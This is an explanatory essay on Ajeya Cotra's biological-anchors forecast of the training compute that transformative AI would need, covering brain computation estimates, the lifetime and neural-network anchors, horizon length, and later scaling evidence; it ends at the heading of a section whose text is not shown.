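# How much compute would transformative AI need? The biological anchors, the "special sauce" question, and how forecasters weight them

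## What compute-based forecasts ask, and the brain estimate they start from

Compute-based forecasts of AI estimate how much computation it would take to train a very capable system, and then when somebody will be able to pay for it. Training turns a neural network, made of simple arithmetic units whose connections start out random, into something that can do a task. An algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the connections slightly, then repeats this millions or billions of times, and each repetition takes computation. The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the computation needed from biological quantities, such as how much computation a human brain does as a person grows up.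 Cotra circulated the report as a draft for feedback.

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had already based forecasts on the brain. They plotted the falling price of hardware and looked for the point at which a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Forecasts in that tradition tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. The standard objection is that a computer also needs software, and nobody knows how to write the brain's. Machine learning makes this objection easier to quantify, because training produces software that nobody could write by hand, and the compute used in training can be measured. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that needs about ten billion operations to label one picture and took about a billion times as many to train. Cotra extended the older forecasts by estimating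 how much compute it would take to train something as large as a brain.

### Transformative AI, and the units

Cotra forecasts transformative AI, which she defines as AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She makes this measurable by requiring a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which would cut the world economy's doubling time from roughly 25 years to two and a half. The definition doesn't specify how the software works. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that Open Philanthropy wanted a term for the thing that could go very well or very badly, without first having to settle whether it would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings.

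A forecast needs something more concrete, so Cotra substitutes a single trained model, general enough that many copies working across the economy would cause the acceleration. She pictures a virtual worker that can do what a human employee can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thinks such a worker would be enough, and probably not far more than enough. This substitute could mislead in either direction. Many specialised models plus some ordinary programming might transform the economy before any single model could, or the data and training environments might be lacking even when there is money for the computation. Cotra expected these errors to matter less than the uncertainty within her calculation, where the estimate of the computation required spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

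An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 1e24 means 10 to the power 24. The total amount of computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a brain. In 2020, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and could reach 1e14 FLOP/s, or roughly 1e19 FLOP in a full day at top speed. The most advanced AI that year was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, puts its training at about 1e23 FLOP, which would take one V100 some ten thousand days at top speed.

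### How much, and when affordable

Cotra splits the forecast into two parts. One estimates the training requirement, which is the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of a stated year, in her case 2020. Nobody in 2020 had experience of training at that scale, so the definition has to assume some time to experiment. A later compute-centric framework from Open Philanthropy spells out this assumption. The requirement is the amount of compute with which the experts of 2020 would have succeeded, given about two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run.

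The other half asks when a developer could afford that amount. Three things move the date: the price of computation, the willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They multiply. A training run comes within reach in the first year when

*dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ training requirement with 2020 algorithms.*

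The left-hand side is effective compute. If algorithms become ten times as efficient as they were in 2020, each physical FLOP counts as ten. Defining the requirement in terms of a single year's algorithms keeps the two sides independent, so someone can accept Cotra's view of the brain and reject her view of chip prices, or vice versa.

Cotra's estimate for 2020, which she calls optimistic, is 1e17 FLOP per dollar. At that price, a training run requiring 1e31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion. If computation became ten times cheaper and algorithms ten times more efficient, the same result would cost $1 trillion. Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, explained the method in plain language in *Forecasting transformative AI*. It estimates that training a model larger than the brain on tasks lasting days to months would cost around a million trillion dollars at current prices, far more than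 the world's wealth. It also describes AI companies growing until they can spend a trillion dollars or more on training. Cotra projects that the price of computation will halve about every two and a half years and that spending will rise to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

### Why compute, and why one large model

Another way to forecast AI is to compare what it could do twenty years ago with what it can do today and extend the trend. Cotra calls this extrapolating subjective impressiveness, and she objects that nobody agrees on how to measure impressiveness, whereas compute can be measured in FLOP. She had heard some people reason that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so the goal was a thousand years off, and others reason that vision, hearing, motor control and language were all solved, so somebody only had to put them together. Filan pressed her on whether a biological anchor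 merely lends false precision to a wide-open question. She answered that the anchors do carry some information. They left her unsure between about 10 years and 80, while the impressiveness arguments taken together would leave her unsure between one year and a thousand.

Compute is easy to measure, but it may not be the quantity that matters most. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a visual guide to Cotra's report in 2022, lists reasons to think that compute is the scarce ingredient. Many deep learning methods are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. Performance also improves predictably as training runs grow. And training compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, against a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a figure that comes from computer vision alone. These are good reasons to think that compute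 drove past progress, but weaker evidence that enough of it would produce transformative AI. Karnofsky notes that the method assumes transformative AI would probably follow once somebody could pay for the computation, even though a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a model an enormous number of tries at a task such as original science, which may be prohibitively hard.

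Training one huge model by trial and error is a crude way to build transformative AI. Researchers who find a more efficient method will presumably use it, so forecasters can treat the compute needed for the crude method as a rough upper limit on the difficulty. Epoch AI calls this a "soft upper bound". Karnofsky describes several ways transformative AI could arrive sooner than this bound implies. Programmers might write part of the system by hand, or researchers might train a model to be good at being trained. Companies might build many specialised systems for commercial reasons and later combine them. Limited AI might also earn enough money, or make chips cheap enough, to bring the huge training run forward. The bound is soft because the crude method might itself fail, whether for lack of data or because today's training methods cannot find the right model at any size. Cotra leaves a 10%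 chance that the requirement is higher than any of her anchors predicts.

### From synapses to operations per second

Every anchor depends, directly or indirectly, on how much computation a nervous system performs. Cotra told Filan that the human brain's FLOP/s was the most important number in the forecast to get right. Open Philanthropy therefore had a second researcher, Joseph Carlsmith, work only on estimating it. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts in neuroscience and other fields.

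He looks for a FLOP/s budget large enough to perform any cognitive task the brain performs, given the right software. This is a narrower question than how powerful the brain is, and he does not claim that the brain is "equivalent" to a computer of that speed. In his own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists to study. Counting the bricks in that bridge shows how many are enough, but not the smallest number needed, since a better design might use fewer.

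The method he trusts most follows the signals between cells. Neurons signal one another with electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at junctions called synapses. Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out most of the biology. The arithmetic is then short:

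- The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second. That makes 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses every second.
- Simple models of what one such event does to the receiving neuron cost about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the process is more complicated.
- The product is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Computing whether each neuron fires also takes processing. With about 1e11 neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, this again takes 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits into the same range, though he counts it among the larger uncertainties. He expects the brain's other signalling mechanisms, such as slower chemical signals and local electric fields, to add little to the total because they tend to be slower, less precise in space, or less common than ordinary spikes.

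He uses his other methods mostly as checks. One takes the compute an artificial image classifier needs to match the ten images per second a person can manage, then scales it up according to the share of the brain that might be doing the same work. With middling assumptions this gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, but he describes some of the inputs as "very made-up". A similar exercise with networks that predict the firing of cells in the retina gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Physics also sets a rough upper limit. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an idealised computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. This limit may not apply to the brain, which need not rely on operations that erase information as a chip's do.

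Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts less than 10% on more than 1e21 being necessary. Less compute might be enough because the brain may waste much of its activity on noise and redundancy, and because evolution could never redesign it from scratch. But one detailed artificial model of a single neuron would imply about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith finds the case for lower numbers stronger, but admits that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than to show that no smaller amount would be.

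Cotra adopts 1e15 as her central value, or about one operation per synapse per second. Many people find this much too simple for an organ as mysterious as the brain, and she grants that whether someone accepts the argument depends partly on taste. The uncertainty grows where her method estimates training compute from the size of the model. A tenfold error in the model's FLOP becomes roughly a hundredfold error in the training requirement, because a bigger model also needs more data.

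### From a brain to a model

Cotra measures a model's compute in FLOP per subjective second, because a model can run at any speed and comparing its FLOP/s with a brain's would be misleading. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that runs at a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads a thousand times as fast uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

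Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the estimate for the human brain. She subtracts one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and adds two because human designs tend to be less efficient than the products of evolution. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had briefly compared technologies with their natural counterparts and found the technologies about one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy consumption. Cotra's own examples are mixed. Eyes are better than cameras in resolution, size and cost, but solar panels convert sunlight into energy better than leaves do and are much worse only in manufacturing cost. The factor of ten is a judgement about 2020 designs, which she expected to keep improving. On the same scale, Karnofsky places GPT-3 a little below a mouse.

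A training requirement depends on how long training lasts as well as on the rate of computation. The six anchors estimate this requirement in two ways. The lifetime and evolution anchors start from a total amount of biological computation. The other four start from the 1e16 model and work out how much training data it needs from its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and its effective horizon length. The horizon length is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. The medians below come from Cotra's text. Epoch AI's guide gives 1e32 for the short horizon, 1e37 for the long one and 1e33 for the genome.

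| Anchor | Claim | Median training requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, times a factor for less efficient methods | 1e27, or 1e28 after Cotra marks down amounts that companies could already afford |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model that performs about ten times the brain's computation, built like the networks of 2020, can learn from feedback that typically takes half a minute | 1e31 |
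| Genome | A model that performs about ten times the brain's computation needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but each lesson takes years | 3e33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same model as for the short horizon, with feedback that typically takes nine hours | 3e34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model again, with feedback that typically takes a year | 1e38 |
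| Evolution | Training takes about as much computation as all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans | 1e41 |

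## The human lifetime anchor

The lowest figure in the table belongs to the lifetime anchor. The thinking behind it is that artificial learning should be about as efficient as human learning. Cotra counts the brain's computation from birth to full productivity, which she puts at about 32 years, or a billion seconds. With her central estimate of the brain's speed, the sum is:

*1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.*

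That much computation cost about $10 million at 2020 prices. DeepMind had already spent about a tenth as much on AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training run used about 1e23 FLOP, the most of any in 2019. Taken literally, the anchor implied that a moderately rich company could have built transformative AI in 2020. Cotra instead multiplies the compute estimate by about a thousand, and even then gives the anchor only a 5% chance of being the right one.

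### From 1e24 to 1e28

Part of the multiplier reflects how far human designs fall short of nature's. Christiano compared the two and found a larger gap in the energy needed to manufacture them (three to five orders of magnitude) than in the energy they consume (one to three). Cotra, who also used this comparison to set the size of her model, thinks the computation in a lifetime is more like the energy needed to make a brain than the energy needed to run one, so she expects a larger gap here.

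The rest comes from how learning algorithms compare with human learning. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which would take a human about 100 billion seconds, or 100 lifetimes, to read. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, used 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar used 10,000. None of these systems was transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect a transformative one to need much less data. A bigger model also needs more data, as well as more computation per subjective second. Evolution may also give babies a head start, such as an intuitive grasp of faces, the structure of language or how objects move. Researchers would have to find out how to build these in, or train the model for longer until it caught up.

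Cotra settles on a factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily" and spreads her uncertainty widely around it. If this is the right anchor, she gives about a 50% chance that 1e27 FLOP would have been enough with 2020 methods, and leaves a long tail of much larger requirements. Finally, for every anchor, she discounts levels of compute that companies had already used or could easily have bought, since nobody had built transformative AI with them. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, all from the low end, and raises the median to 1e28.

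Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, objects in *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021) that the thousandfold factor counts the inefficiency of human technology twice. The 1e15 FLOP/s figure already describes what a silicon computer would need to do the brain's work. He estimates that such a computer might draw about 200 kilowatts on existing hardware, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another thousand, on the grounds that human artefacts are generally worse than natural ones, would count that inefficiency again. Byrnes expects the right factor to be well below one once engineers have had a few years to optimise, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it more directly. In his example, one line of code that calculates a sine replaces a loop of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round and round.

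This is a good reply to the analogy with manufacturing, but it doesn't address the evidence about data. Byrnes sets that evidence aside by assuming that researchers discover the brain's learning algorithm and that it is fundamentally different from today's networks. He says he doesn't exactly believe this and is only asking what would follow. Without that assumption, the factor of a thousand is mostly a guess at how far the learning methods of 2020 fell short of a person's.

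### A learner this efficient exists

The case for taking 1e24 seriously runs as follows:

- A person gets from birth to full productivity on about a billion seconds of experience.
- The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Recording even one bit per synapse would take more than ten thousand times the genome's capacity, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.
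- Some learning process therefore turns one lifetime of data, and about 1e24 FLOP, into a capable adult.

The argument shows that such a process is possible. But Cotra's training requirement covers only the methods of 2020 with two to five years of work on them, so the argument also needs the premise that researchers could get close to human efficiency in that time. Cotra sees two ways this could happen. A transformative model might be 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than she expects and learn from feedback that arrives within seconds. Or a brain-sized model might beat the usual trends in data efficiency by a wide margin on at least one transformative task. She thinks the first is unlikely because it would make human designs much more efficient than the brain, and she knew of no plausible path to the second.

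A lifetime of experience also takes 32 years of real time unless the computer runs faster than a brain or many copies learn at once. In the discussion under his article, Byrnes asks whether ten copies of a model could each spend an hour on a different activity and then pool what they learned. A commenter points out that GPT-3 and OpenAI Five already did something similar, learning from batches of millions of tokens or experiences at a time. Byrnes accepts that this helps, but he doesn't know how much, because some lessons have to come before others, as when a child has to learn multiplication before advanced algebra.

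### What a newborn starts with

The human genome holds 750 megabytes, which is too little to store an adult's knowledge but plenty for a learning algorithm and a rough wiring plan. Evolution shaped nervous systems for about 600 million years before the first human was born, and the estimate of 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime does not include that process.

Commenters on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* disagree about whether evolution belongs in the sum. One view is that evolution was the brain's training. The reply is that training a network corresponds much better to learning within a lifetime, and that the genome corresponds to the code a programmer writes beforehand. On this second view, 1e24 FLOP is the compute needed to run a program that already exists, and researchers still have to write that program. Writing it could take little compute if a few good ideas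 are enough, since a person can reason about a design, whereas evolution could only try variants. If researchers have to find the design by blind search, the compute needed could approach the evolution anchor.

The strength of the anchor depends on how much of a child's learning efficiency is inborn and how hard that part is to reproduce. Recent comparisons between children and language models are relevant to both questions.

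### How much less data people need

*Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on the language that individual children hear, puts a child's input during early development at 1e7 to 1e8 words, compared with 1e12 to 1e13 for many modern models. An average person of college age has experienced about 350 million words, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). Many modern models therefore train on roughly 3,000 to 30,000 times as many words as a young adult has encountered. For GPT-3, the ratio is about 650. Cotra's figure is lower, at 100 lifetimes, because she counts every second of 32 years as reading time.

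These ratios compare how much each learner received, which may be far more than it needed. For example, researchers often measure a model's grammar with BLiMP, which tests whether it rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Guessing scores about 0.5. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a small model called Pythia-160M reached 0.744 after about 230 billion words, whereas a child of 13 has had about 100 million. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports 0.75 for the older model GPT-2 after only 100 million words, and 0.80 for ELC-BERT, which has a different design, after 10 million. The comparison is loose because the networks and texts differ, but most of Pythia's training text seems to have added little to its grammar.

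Other parts of grammar are harder to learn from a small amount of text. The same retrospective describes models that failed at forming questions after 10 million words and failed in much the same way after 50 million. Several studies it cites find that children reach adult-like syntax by age five from about 50 million words, so the models seem to need something other than more text of the same kind.

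Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured how efficiency changes as learning goes on. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the chance that a child says a word depends on the child's ability minus the word's difficulty, and ability grows in proportion to the logarithm of age:

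*ability = baseline + κ × log(age).*

A κ of 1 means that hearing a word counts for as much at age three as at age one, and a higher κ means that later experience counts for more. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and the models' κ stayed around 1.

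Frank offers two explanations for why the children's learning accelerates. One is that their memory and processing speed mature, and the other is that they use the language they already know to work out what new words mean. The lifetime anchor looks more achievable if the second matters most, because a network might acquire that skill through training, whereas engineers would have to design a substitute for maturation. Frank's results don't separate the two, because they depend on how well a statistical model fits, not on an experiment that changes how children learn. He thinks the order of the material is an unlikely cause, because giving language models simpler text first hasn't improved them.

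Word counts leave out what children see and touch, and how people respond to them. For this reason, both *Reading Without a Reader* and the study of verb phrases warn against treating a child's words and a model's tokens as equivalent. A large model also learns facts about far more subjects than any one person, and some of its extra text goes toward that breadth. These differences make the gap harder to interpret, but a factor in the thousands is too large to confidently attribute to them alone.

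A model can also train on far more data than a human sees while using less compute. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and training used about six operations per parameter for each token. Training on 100 lifetimes of text therefore took about 3e23 FLOP. That is a third of the computation in one human lifetime, because training used about a three-hundredth as much computation per subjective second as a brain does.

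### Whether somebody would have noticed

Cotra's other major reason for doubting the anchor is economic. Even with the thousandfold factor, the anchor implied a substantial probability that a training run smaller than AlphaStar's could have produced a transformative model, and a large probability that $30 million to $1 billion would have paid for one. Many companies had that much money, but none had done it. She argues that if the anchor were right, investors were also badly mispricing AI companies, and the world economy was about to jump from roughly 3% annual growth to 30% with no intermediate stage.

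Byrnes answers that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has discovered. This is correct, and it limits the economic argument. The failure of rich companies to build transformative AI is evidence about the methods they had, but it provides very little evidence about the cost of training with an undiscovered method.

### What larger training runs have shown

Developers have since far exceeded the raw figure of 1e24 FLOP. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, as Epoch AI noted in 2022, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4 at around 2e25. By 2025, published estimates for the largest runs had reached about 5e26, or 500 lifetimes of brain computation. None of the resulting models has made the world economy grow ten times faster. This refutes by a wide margin the claim that 1e24 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI with the methods of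 2020, since later developers had better methods as well as more compute.

Existing training runs have not ruled out the adjusted anchor. A run of 5e26 FLOP is a twentieth of the anchor's 1e28 median, before allowing for better algorithms. Cotra expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, which gives a three- to sixfold gain between 2020 and 2025 and leaves effective compute short of the median. If algorithms instead improved as fast as computer vision algorithms did in the 2010s, the largest runs of 2025 were already close to the median. Passing it would make the anchor less likely but not rule it out, because half of the anchor's probability lies above that point.

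Compute has also grown faster than some forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* gave a central projection of about 8e25 FLOP for the largest run of 2025, with an upper limit of about 1.4e26. Leaving aside algorithmic progress, it projected that the largest run would pass the lowest of Cotra's anchors around August 2030. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds growth of four to five times a year. Starting from 5e26 FLOP in 2025, compute growing at that rate would reach 1e28 in about two years. Electricity need not prevent a run of that size by the end of the decade, since Epoch AI calculates that the data centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP.

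A training run that uses 1e24 FLOP doesn't necessarily repeat what a child does. A developer can spend that compute on a brain-sized network that learns from one lifetime of data, or on a much smaller network that learns from thousands of lifetimes of data, as language models do. Some forecasters treat the ability to train a brain-sized network for a full lifetime, the brain-and-lifetime milestone, as a reason to expect transformative AI soon. Byrnes's version of the anchor, in which 1e24 FLOP or less is enough for a learning algorithm like the brain's, also remains open. Larger runs with existing methods can't refute it, and the compute estimate can't be used to predict when anyone will find the algorithm.

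## The neural network anchors: a brain-sized model with short, medium or long training tasks

The lifetime anchor is based on the assumption that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a person does. The three neural network anchors instead use the brain only as a guide to the model's size, and assume that its data needs follow the trend among the networks of 2020. They differ only in the effective horizon length. Changing that length moves the estimate from 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty.

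### The training formula

Cotra estimates the training requirement with one multiplication:

*training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.*

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. Her central value is 1e16.
- H is the effective horizon length, or the number of subjective seconds of experience in one lesson.
- K × P^α is the number of lessons. P is the number of parameters, and the constants K and α express how the data needs of existing networks grow with their size. In one of her worked examples, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8.

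An exponent below 1 means the data grows more slowly than the model. If α is 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as much data. It also performs about ten times as many operations per subjective second, so training it takes about 63 times as much compute.

H is harder to estimate, because the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change helped varies widely between tasks. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, Epoch AI suggests that H might be the length of the sentence. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company can give none for months or years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an article by a researcher at Epoch AI, puts the difference between those two tasks at up to eight orders of magnitude.

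The effective horizon can also be longer than the delay before feedback. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a 2025 article by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes Cotra's reasons. Feedback may be rare or noisy, luck may affect the outcome, and some very important situations rarely come up. A manager who waits a year to see the result of a decision may need many years to tell good judgement from luck.

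### Where 3e14 parameters comes from

A network processes each input in a forward pass, which uses each parameter for a roughly fixed number of operations. In typical designs the number is between 1 and 100. Cotra then estimates that a transformative model working at human speed would make 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second, and supports this range with three comparisons:

- Each synapse in the brain carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times per second.
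- People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about 4, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes per second to keep up.
- People react in about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots in closer to 100, which corresponds to 4 to 10 actions per second.

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per subjective second. A model that performs 1e16 operations per subjective second would therefore have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra expects researchers to favour designs with fewer parameters, since those need less data, so she divides 1e16 by about 30. This gives 3e14 parameters, which is within Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses in the brain.

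The factor of 30 reflects how engineers built networks in 2020, but other designs are possible. The chess computer Deep Blue did a great deal of computation with few learned parameters. At the other extreme, mixture-of-experts models such as Google's GShard use only a small fraction of their parameters on each pass. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) suggests that for models like these, computation per forward pass may be a better measure of size than the parameter count. A tenfold error in P changes Cotra's estimate by a factor of 6.3, which is small compared with the uncertainty about H.

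### From half a minute to a year

Cotra considers horizons from one to one billion subjective seconds and divides them into three categories, each spanning a factor of a thousand. The lower end is close to the shortest horizons on which developers trained models in 2020. The upper end, about 32 years, is longer than a human ancestor would have taken to grow up and reproduce.

For the short category, the central values give:

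- (3e14)^0.8 is about 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 lessons, or about two per parameter.
- At 32 subjective seconds per lesson, training takes 2e16 subjective seconds. That is about 20 million lifetimes of the length used in the lifetime anchor.
- At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the total is 2e32 FLOP.

Cotra's own median is 1e31, twenty times lower than the product of the central values in the formula. The two can differ because she combines whole probability distributions for the quantities. The gap is smaller for the longer horizons.

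| Category | Range of H | Median H | Product of central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1e6 seconds (17 minutes to 12 days) | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long | 1e6 to 1e9 seconds (12 days to 32 years) | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

Cotra gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long category, which must be a mistake. A range starting there would span more than four orders of magnitude and have a median of about two months. A lower end of 1e6 seconds (about 12 days) fits both the span and the median she states, and Epoch AI gives the same figure.

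### How Chinchilla changed the data term

Estimates of how much data a network needs changed in 2022. Before then, researchers had measured the best size for a language model as growing with training compute to the power of about 0.73. Since training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, data would grow as compute to the power 0.27. A model with ten times as many parameters would then need only 2.3 times as much data, which corresponds to an α of 0.37. Cotra had already used a more cautious α of 0.8.

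Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the language model Chinchilla, measured the relationship more carefully and found a power of about 0.50. With that power, data grows in direct proportion to parameters, so α is 1. Their work showed that a fair measurement can require a separate training run for each compute budget, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) scheduled for that budget, because snapshots from a single long run can mislead. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* treats the Chinchilla result as the most careful measurement for language at scale, and notes that some theoretical work also points to an exponent of 1.

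K and α in Cotra's formula together describe a single trend line, so if you raise α to 1, you have to lower K to keep the line fitted to the same existing models. If the old and new lines agree for a model the size of GPT-3, they differ by a factor of about four at 3e14 parameters, and the short-horizon product rises from 2e32 to about 9e32 FLOP. The medium and long products rise by the same factor. Leaving K at 1,700 would instead raise the requirement almost 800-fold.

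This increase applies because the anchor fixes the model's size in advance. Chinchilla showed that, for a fixed amount of compute, a smaller model trained on more data would perform better than a larger one trained on less. A developer who is free to choose the model's size can therefore reach a given level of performance with less compute than before.

The exponent is still uncertain outside language. Hilton and colleagues measured it for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward instead of from correct answers. Across several video games and a toy task, the best model size grew as compute to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. They warn against taking these values literally, and their measurements couldn't rule out a true value of 0.5 everywhere. If the lines again meet at the size of GPT-3, an exponent of 0.4 would raise Cotra's requirement about 180-fold, while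 0.8 would cut it about 60-fold.

### Does data grow in proportion to the horizon?

Cotra's formula also implies that doubling H doubles the data. Hilton and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which a model sees a handwritten digit at each step and immediately earns a point for the right label. They then changed the learning algorithm so that it shared the credit for each point among more of the model's earlier guesses. Those guesses had nothing to do with the point, so the change lengthened the horizon and left the task itself alone. They varied the horizon, h, from 1 step to 256 and counted the steps the model took to reach 99% accuracy. The count closely followed a straight line:

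*steps needed = a + b × h.*

The constant a is the data needed to learn to recognise digits, and b × h is the extra data needed to work out which guess earned the reward. The relationship approaches Cotra's when the horizon is long enough that b × h is much larger than a. At shorter horizons, lengthening the horizon adds less to the data requirement than her formula implies. Multiplying the data needed at a horizon of 1 by h gives (a + b) × h, which is too high. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether a is negligible for any realistic task. Their toy task also leaves out exploration. In most jobs a learner must first stumble on something that works, and that may become much harder as feedback gets rarer.

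Other experiments suggest that a long horizon can prevent a model from learning a task at all. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained models on fixed records of simulated robots, with up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods could solve all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Scores levelled off well below the maximum as the data grew, and networks up to 35 times larger didn't fix the problem.

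The researchers traced much of this to the way many such methods learn to predict future reward. At each step the model adjusts its prediction to match its own prediction for the next step, so errors build up over a long chain. They tested this with a simulated combination lock in which the model had to memorise between 256 and 4,096 correct moves. A method that looked 64 moves ahead performed better on long locks than one that looked one move ahead. On the robot tasks, techniques that shortened the horizon improved results substantially, even with the original small networks.

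For methods like these, extra data can't simply make up for a longer horizon, contrary to the formula. The finding doesn't apply directly to language models, because errors don't build up in this way when a model learns to predict the next word. But it is a reason to doubt that a long-horizon training run would work at 1e38 FLOP just because the formula gives that figure.

### The case for long horizons

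Cotra argues that transformative work requires learning new skills quickly. To make the economy grow ten times faster, a model would have to take over a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. Either way, it would face problems that weren't in its training data and have to learn about them roughly as efficiently as a person does.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, learns far less efficiently than a person. It makes the same kind of small correction after every example, whereas a person can reason about what an example means. Decades of use hadn't dramatically improved its efficiency, so Cotra doubts that researchers will hand-write a learning algorithm that matches a human. She thinks they would more likely use gradient descent to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

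Over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years, natural selection favoured animals that learned well. Cotra infers that it might take about as long as one generation to tell which of two similar models is better at learning. She takes only the length of the test from evolution here, not the total amount of computation.

One way to train such a model would be to put many copies of it in a rich simulated world, where they compete and cooperate over episodes that last several subjective years. OpenAI did this on a very small scale with teams that played hide-and-seek and developed strategies nobody had taught them. Alternatively, a model could spend a few subjective years working on a theorem or a novel before a person judges the result. Either kind of training would have to run thousands of forward passes per second to finish in a reasonable time, so people could supply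 only a tiny share of the feedback.

The weakest part of this argument is inferring horizon length from generation length. Evolution could select animals only by whether they survived and had offspring, but an engineer can teach a model something and test it the next day. Cotra calls generation length a naive default and accepts that the real figure could be much lower.

Her formula does offer an explanation for the poor results of meta-learning up to 2020. Suppose researchers wanted a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, with each lesson taking about an hour. Cotra assumes a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. The formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 price, and nobody had reason to spend that much on learning games. (Her printed calculation uses 1e11 for the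 number of parameters, but the total fits 3e9.)

GPT-4 later used about that much compute, but OpenAI didn't devote it to learning new games, so GPT-4 didn't test the estimate. In 2025, AI Futures Project described how Anthropic's model Claude spent hours wandering through levels of *Pokémon* that a person could finish in minutes. This is some evidence that the training methods of the time didn't automatically produce the ability.

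### The case for short horizons

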